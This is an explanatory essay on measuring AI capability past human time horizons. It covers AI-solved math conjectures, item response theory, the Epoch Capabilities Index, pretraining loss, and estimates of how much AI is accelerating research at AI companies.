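Mathematics has the same difficulty, and nobody knows in advance whether a task is even possible. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n increases.

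In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system, to construct sets of points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter proof and comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Noga Alon, believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

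Even so, the human time might be short. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI gave its model the problem about two weeks before the announcement. In that time, nine people working 40-hour weeks could have spent at most about 720 hours on the solution. If Wood is right, one person with the knowledge of all nine could have solved the 80-year-old problem within about four months.

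The second case is the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near every point, and the conjecture was that the map can then be undone over the whole space.

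In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it with Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer on the day of the announcement. The announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The result therefore doesn't show what Fable would have done without people, which is what an agent's time horizon describes.

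A person can check the map by hand in minutes, but finding it is much harder. Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a map of this kind has to satisfy roughly 1,300 equations at once for the determinant to be constant. Each of its three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients. Even if each coefficient could take only three values, there would be more than 10^171 maps to try, and a blind search would take longer than the age of the universe. Neither the checking time nor the search time is a useful estimate of how long a good mathematician would have taken to find the map.

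The third case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The goal is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and each additional switch doubles the number. Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized that every method of solving the puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

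OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by one of its models on October 26, 2026. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. Both results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The achievement was purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store.

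The human time for this task depends on what counts as finishing it. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable. He, Paturi and others worked with the computer scientist Ryan Williams on a clearer version, and a working group plans to write a proof that people can follow in full. The model finished the task if a proof that a computer accepts is enough. But if experts must be able to understand the proof, people did part of the work, and the human time would have to include that part.

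Both companies' models succeeded at a task without a length, so their horizons can't show which is better. The successes don't provide a success rate either. The unit distance problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI tried. In another project, OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many others it had tried without success. An agent that solved ten problems out of ten would be far more reliable than one that solved the same ten out of a thousand.

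### Years open and hours worked

The age of a problem is a poor measure of its length. One person working full time on the unit distance problem since 1946 would have put in about 160,000 hours. Nobody did this, and the hours that mathematicians spent on it could be far more or far fewer.

A famous problem doesn't necessarily attract much effort. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for nearly 170 years by August 2026. Scientific American reported that month that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it, because they considered the attempt a waste of time.

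Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort on the unit distance problem went into trying to prove Erdős's conjecture. The conjecture is false, so no amount of time would have been enough. The hours spent on a proof are weak evidence of how long it takes to find a counterexample, which was the task the model completed.

Few people were in a position to succeed at that task. According to Bloom, it required a good mathematician to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a widely believed conjecture, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample of this kind. He thought of using a sequence of ever more complicated number systems, as the model later did, but found the idea intimidating and made no progress. Will Sawin explains that there was little encouragement because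 extending the grid in the natural way to any single number system of the relevant kind gives a result no better than Erdős's.

When nobody has completed a task, the unfinished attempts, which statisticians call censored data, can still give a lower bound on the average time to success. Suppose this average is m hours and the chance of success is the same in every hour. The chance of no success in T total hours of work is then e^(−T/m), which is below 5% when m is less than about T/3. One can therefore be 95% confident that the average time is at least about a third of the total hours worked.

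Suppose 500 mathematicians spent an average of 200 hours each on the unit distance problem, or 100,000 hours in total. The table shows how the bound depends on the share of those hours that went into looking for a counterexample.

| Share of hours spent on a counterexample | Hours that count | Lower bound on the average time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 33,000 hours (17 working years) |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,300 hours (1.7 working years) |
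| 2% | 2,000 | 670 hours (4 months) |

Wood's estimate of up to 720 hours fits only the last row. This isn't a contradiction, because she was describing a group with unusually suitable knowledge, while the table assumes that everyone has the same chance per hour. Someone who has never studied algebraic number theory may have almost no chance of finding this counterexample, however long they work. Counting their hours raises the bound without adding evidence about the people who could have succeeded.

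A lower bound on a task's length can support a claim that an agent has completed a task longer than a given length, but we can't use it to rank two agents. If one agent has solved a problem that takes at least 670 hours and another has solved one that takes at least 33,000, the first problem might still be longer.

### Asking experts how long it would take

METR already uses experts' estimates for tasks that it can't afford to time. It could also ask experts to estimate tasks that nobody has completed, but their answers would depend on when it asked. Before July 2026, an expert would have had to estimate how long it would take to prove or disprove the Jacobian conjecture without knowing whether it was true. On the day it was announced, the counterexample looked like a miraculous coincidence. Mathematicians then worked out a geometric explanation, and Tao derived the map step by step by multiplying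 simple polynomials. Someone who has read that derivation would probably guess a much shorter time than someone who has seen only the final formula.

Bloom's reaction to the unit distance result changed in a similar way. In April 2026 he included the problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems, and he was surprised when AI solved it a month later. His surprise lessened when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that the construction generalised Erdős's own. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

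Collecting estimates before any agent tries the problems would avoid this hindsight. If experts had rated a hundred open problems, and one agent solved half of those rated at a year while another solved half of those rated at ten years, the second agent would very likely be better at that kind of mathematics. The ranking of the agents would be more trustworthy than the estimated times. METR can compare its estimates for ordinary tasks with later timings, but nobody could ever discover that the experts' estimates for these problems were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

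W. T. Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests a more systematic version, which he developed with his research group. Instead of asking how long a proof would take, one asks how much help an expert would need to reconstruct it. Gowers measures the help in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two options, and gives the difficulty as roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length of the shortest sufficient hint and t is the time needed to finish the proof after receiving it. The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k hints of that length. Gowers adds that a full account would include the time spent exploring them.

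That time can be enormous. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find out whether a hint works. Trying all 5-bit hints would take 3,200 hours, or 1.6 working years. Trying all 10-bit hints would take about 102,000 hours, which is more than a 40-year career, and trying all 20-bit hints would take more than 50,000 working years. The method can therefore assign a finite human time to tasks that no person could live long enough to finish.

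The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, which is a single bit of information. Gowers thinks it should count for more, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He suspects that the complete hint is still fairly short, and that a related result, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved without AI, would have needed a much longer one. If he is right, the method could distinguish an agent that finds only proofs whose hints are short from one that also finds proofs whose hints are long, even if both succeed at everything people have done. However, nobody can write the hint until the proof is known, so the method can't assign a length to an unsolved problem.

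### Teams and better tools

A problem that is beyond any one person might still be possible for a team. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved, meant to test AI. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI suggested that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in one week. For a department of 40 people, a week is 1,600 hours of work, or 200 hours per problem if they solved eight. But perhaps only three people would know enough to work on any given problem, which would make it 120 hours. OpenAI also notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

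The unit distance problem shows why a team's hours don't measure the same thing as METR's hours. Wood's group would have succeeded because it combined specialists who don't usually work together. She also points out that, without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble that group or to direct it towards a counterexample. The team's hours leave out the step of identifying the right people and the right question. They could still be used to compare agents if the team were the same each time. An agent that solves problems that would take a particular department a year is probably stronger, at least in that department's subjects, than one limited to problems that would take it a week.

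Wood's estimate can no longer be tested by experiment, because the counterexample is public and a mathematician who has heard of it already has the most useful hint. Quanta Magazine reports that people improved on the counterexample within weeks, but they also started from the model's idea.

One could instead ask how long a person would need with better tools, but the tools can be too good, as chess shows. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the engine Stockfish 8 would have played at about 3,000 Elo on an ordinary computer from 1997, and at Kasparov's level on one from 1994. A beginner who copied its moves from the 1994 computer would have played as well as the world champion, and would have needed the computer's thinking time plus a few seconds to move each piece.

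The same thing happens in mathematics. If a person is allowed to use the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, the human part of the task is typing in the question and waiting. Every improvement in the tools would then shorten the tasks and reduce the measured horizon of an agent that had not changed. If the rules allow only software from 2020, nobody has completed the task.

Giving a person fixed tools allows some comparisons between chess engines. An engine that beats a person using Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer but loses to the same person using it on a 1997 computer is weaker than an engine that wins both matches. Adding faster computers could extend the ranking far above human strength. But the person would contribute almost nothing, and the scale would measure computing power rather than hours of human work.

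## Measures of ability that do not use human time

Elo ratings can rank chess engines that no person can beat, because a match between two engines shows which is stronger and by how much. AI agents seldom compete directly, but they attempt the same tasks, and item response theory in effect treats each task as an opponent. This branch of statistics, which examiners use to score standardized tests, estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of who answered which questions correctly.

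Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

Here α is the agent's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a constant that is the same for every agent. If β is 1, and agent A succeeds on half of a set of easy tasks while agent B succeeds on 90%, then B's ability is 2.2 higher than A's, because the log-odds of 90% is 2.2. On a harder set that A has not attempted, B succeeds on half the tasks and a third agent, C, succeeds on 90%. C's ability is therefore 2.2 higher than B's and 4.4 higher than A's. The model predicts that C would succeed on 98.8% of the tasks on which A has a 50% chance, even though A and C have no task in common.

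The method doesn't require knowing how long any of these tasks takes a person, so researchers can include tasks that no person has completed. If one agent settles an open conjecture and the others try and fail, the conjecture counts as a very hard task on the scale. However, each agent must fail at least one task, because the best-fitting ability for an agent that succeeds at everything is infinite. A task that every agent fails also doesn't help distinguish between the agents.

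### From human time to difficulty

METR's formula is close to a Rasch model in which the logarithm of a task's human time serves as its difficulty. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulties instead. In their model, each of TH1.1's 228 tasks has its own difficulty, which depends on its human time through a curve, f, that is the same for all 26 AIs. Tasks of equal length can still differ, and tasks from the same family tend to differ in the same direction. An agent's 50% horizon is roughly the human time at which the curve reaches the difficulty that the agent has an even chance of handling:

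horizon = f⁻¹(α/β)

METR's formula assumes that f is a straight line in log time, but the fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. So an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. The new model substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons in this range, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but made almost no difference for the strongest AIs.

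Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities without converting them to hours. After a linear rescaling, the abilities matched METR's horizons on a log scale almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be estimates of a general ability, expressed in hours. If so, METR's chart would keep almost the same shape without human time, but the numbers on its axis would mean nothing to a reader who hasn't seen the tasks.

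Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours. Suppose an agent's ability corresponds to a horizon of 120 hours if the line continues straight, which is two doublings past the longest task. The same ability would correspond to 480 hours if each doubling of human time past 30 hours added half as much difficulty as before, and to 60 hours if each added twice as much.

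The curve could also level off, with tasks no longer getting harder for agents beyond some length. Any agent with enough ability would then succeed more than half the time at every length, so its horizon would be infinite. Its ability would still be finite, and another agent with an infinite horizon could have a higher ability. The ability scale can therefore rank agents with infinite horizons, as long as there are tasks that at least one of them sometimes fails.

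Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons alongside two other charts. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. The other plots each AI's chance of success on tasks that take humans a given time, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the AI's release date. If METR extended the second chart and the lines for week-long and month-long tasks lay almost on top of each other, a horizon that grew from a week to a month would represent little progress. A check that assumes a straight line would not detect this. Where horizons look doubtful, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the AIs' abilities instead.

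*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same statistics to estimate human times. It reports that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and uses that relationship to infer, from AI models' performance alone, how long the tasks in other benchmarks would take people. It estimates that horizons double about every six months, which is similar to METR's estimate. This method could fill gaps among tasks of ordinary length without timing more people. For tasks longer than any that people have been timed on, the inferred hours only restate the tasks' difficulty, with no human timings to correct them.

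Estimating difficulties separately also shows how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that because of this variation METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, since hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The method did not settle how horizons grow, because four growth curves fitted the data equally well. On one curve, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, and on another, between mid-2028 and early 2032.

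### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates it from models' scores on 41 benchmarks. Few models have scores on all 41, but enough have scores on several for Epoch AI to work out which benchmarks are harder, much as agent B linked A and C above. Each model gets one number, which is higher if it does better on harder benchmarks.

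Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, scores 150. These two values are arbitrary. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Such scores mean little without converting them back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI does with a curve fitted to each benchmark.

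Anson Ho and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found that estimated capabilities had risen in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power. This steady trend makes it possible to look for acceleration. But it doesn't show that AI gains the same amount of ability every year, because the size of one point at the top of the scale depends on the statistical model and on which benchmarks exist there.

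A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. People would be even harder to rate with one number, because most find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, so whether a person or a model scored higher would depend on how many benchmarks of each sort the index included.

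A high ECI score doesn't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The index shares this weakness with METR's horizon because both rely on tasks that are easier to score than most jobs.

Epoch AI calls the ECI "saturation-proof" because it can still compare models that score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, but this works only if someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark is most sensitive to differences in ability near its own difficulty, and that spreading a fixed number of questions over a wider range leaves fewer at each level, which makes the results noisier. Suppose every 10 ECI points multiply the odds of a correct answer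 by 2.7. A model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty then scores 98.2% and a model 50 points above it scores 99.3%, a difference small enough for a few faulty questions to hide.

### Converting an index back into hours

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included METR's own index, the MCI, alongside time horizons. An index helps when human times are scarce, as they are for TH2, but its scores don't show how long a project an agent could take on. The obvious way to estimate a horizon from an index score is to fit a line to models that have both. Naam used a conversion of this kind to compare METR's results with companies' own data.

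The table below gives a rough conversion from ECI scores to horizons under two assumptions about how many points each doubling takes. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, and its horizon can be taken as 40 hours, although METR measured the two models on different task sets. The 16-point difference corresponds to 4.1 doublings of the horizon, or 3.9 points per doubling. The first column of horizons assumes that every further doubling also takes 3.9 points. The second assumes that the next doubling takes 3.9 points and each later one takes 10% fewer than the one before.

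| ECI score | Horizon, straight line | Horizon, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 180 | 12 work weeks | 19 work weeks |
| 200 | 8 working years | 15,000 working years |
| 210 | 50 working years | infinite |

Both conversions agree with the two known points, and no existing human timing could show which is right. The straight line also rules out an infinite horizon by assumption, because it gives every finite score a finite horizon. It is correct only if each extra point of ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor, however high the score, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian warn against, and if future models have the same mix of strengths as past ones. If a company improved only its model's mathematics, the index and the converted horizon would both rise, even though the model couldn't do longer software projects than before.

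### How well a model predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token at a time, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The first stage is called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens. Another name for this number is log-perplexity. It needs no tasks, no human scores and no human times.

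*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The table uses OpenAI's figures as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms and gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens.

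| | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI's data covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one.

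A limit based on loss would cover gains in training efficiency, which a limit on computing power misses. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the company buys no more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently.

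The loss can't reach zero, because two programmers may choose different names for the same variable, and no predictor can always know which name comes next. Nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go. A model near the minimum could keep getting better at research while its loss barely moved.

Loss also has no natural human level. One could ask people to guess the next token in OpenAI's code, but a programmer who guesses badly may still write better software than the model. The size of an improvement in loss doesn't show what new abilities will come with it. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 could not have predicted that a further improvement of 0.15 would lead to new mathematics. People can learn what a model with a given loss can do only by building one and testing it.

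In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's post supports the first point. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity. Two agents built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, even if reinforcement learning has taught one to test its work while the other stops at its first answer. On METR's tasks, the agent that tests its work could finish a week-long project that the other fails.

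A company could game a limit based on loss by leaving text resembling the test out of its training data, which would make the model look weaker than it is. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. Keeping the test text secret would prevent only the first method. Loss is probably most useful as an early indicator within one company, whose staff know what else has changed between two models.

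### How much AI speeds up research

One alternative to testing agents is to measure what happens when people use them. The largest attempt is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

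METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

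The main published measurement behind the doubling uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, describes AECI as drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with scores that aren't comparable to the public ECI. The acceleration therefore depends on points at the top of the scale representing as much improvement as points further down. If points at the top were easier to gain, progress would seem to speed up even if research had not.

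The analysts' other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate.

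METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Readers have only METR's judgment and one noisy measurement, so the estimate is harder to challenge than a time horizon computed from published runs.

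Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI progress doubles in speed, AI must be speeding up researchers by more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, methods must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra puts the necessary speedup in methods at two to three times.

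Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, making discoveries two to three times faster without more experiments takes four to nine times as much labour. Later discoveries are also harder than earlier ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

The result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. For a 2.5-fold speedup in methods, the square-root assumption gives 6.3 times as much labour. The figure is 3.7 times if discovery rises with labour to the power of 0.7, and 21 times if the power is 0.3. Staff estimates support any of these figures only weakly, because people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without AI.

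This measure is useful partly because people have independent reasons to want to know the result. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is crossed when AI doubles the earlier rate of progress, and Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Knowing that a model has a 40-hour time horizon would not be enough to determine whether either threshold had been crossed.

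But the effect depends on the whole company, including its computers, its staff and the number of agents it can afford to run. If the work has to wait for experiments, a far better agent might speed it up only slightly more than its predecessor, so measured acceleration can level off while agents keep improving.

### How far above people

These measures use different comparisons with people, and some can't make one at all.

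| Measure | Where people come in | What a lead over people would mean | When it stops being informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | they attempt the same tasks | better odds of success on each task | the agent no longer fails any task |
| ECI and similar indexes | they take the same benchmarks | higher scores on a particular mix of benchmarks | the hardest benchmarks are too easy |
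| Pretraining loss | nowhere useful | better prediction of text | text has no more predictable patterns |
| Measured acceleration | research without AI is the baseline | more progress than people would make alone | other inputs hold up the work |

Item response theory gives the most direct measure of an agent's lead over human experts. Suppose experts succeed on half of a set of tasks and an agent succeeds on 95%. The agent's odds of success are 19 times as high, equivalent to a lead of about 510 Elo points in chess. If a later agent never fails those tasks, researchers can compare it with the first agent on harder ones and add the two leads, as is done when rating chess engines. No person has to attempt the harder tasks, so the scale can extend well past human ability.

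The sum is only reliable if the same ability matters at every step. If the easier tasks depend mostly on programming skill and the harder ones on mathematical insight, the sum doesn't measure a lead in either. Measured acceleration doesn't need such a chain, because it compares research with and without AI. But it can't separate the effect of better agents from the effect of running more of them.

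Human time could still help readers interpret an ability scale without being its unit. Researchers could give the same tasks to an engineer with a day, an engineer with a week and a team with a month, and mark their scores on the scale. Readers would then know what a score means up to the highest mark. Above that mark, the scale would still show which agent was better and by what odds, without requiring a guess at how long a person would need.
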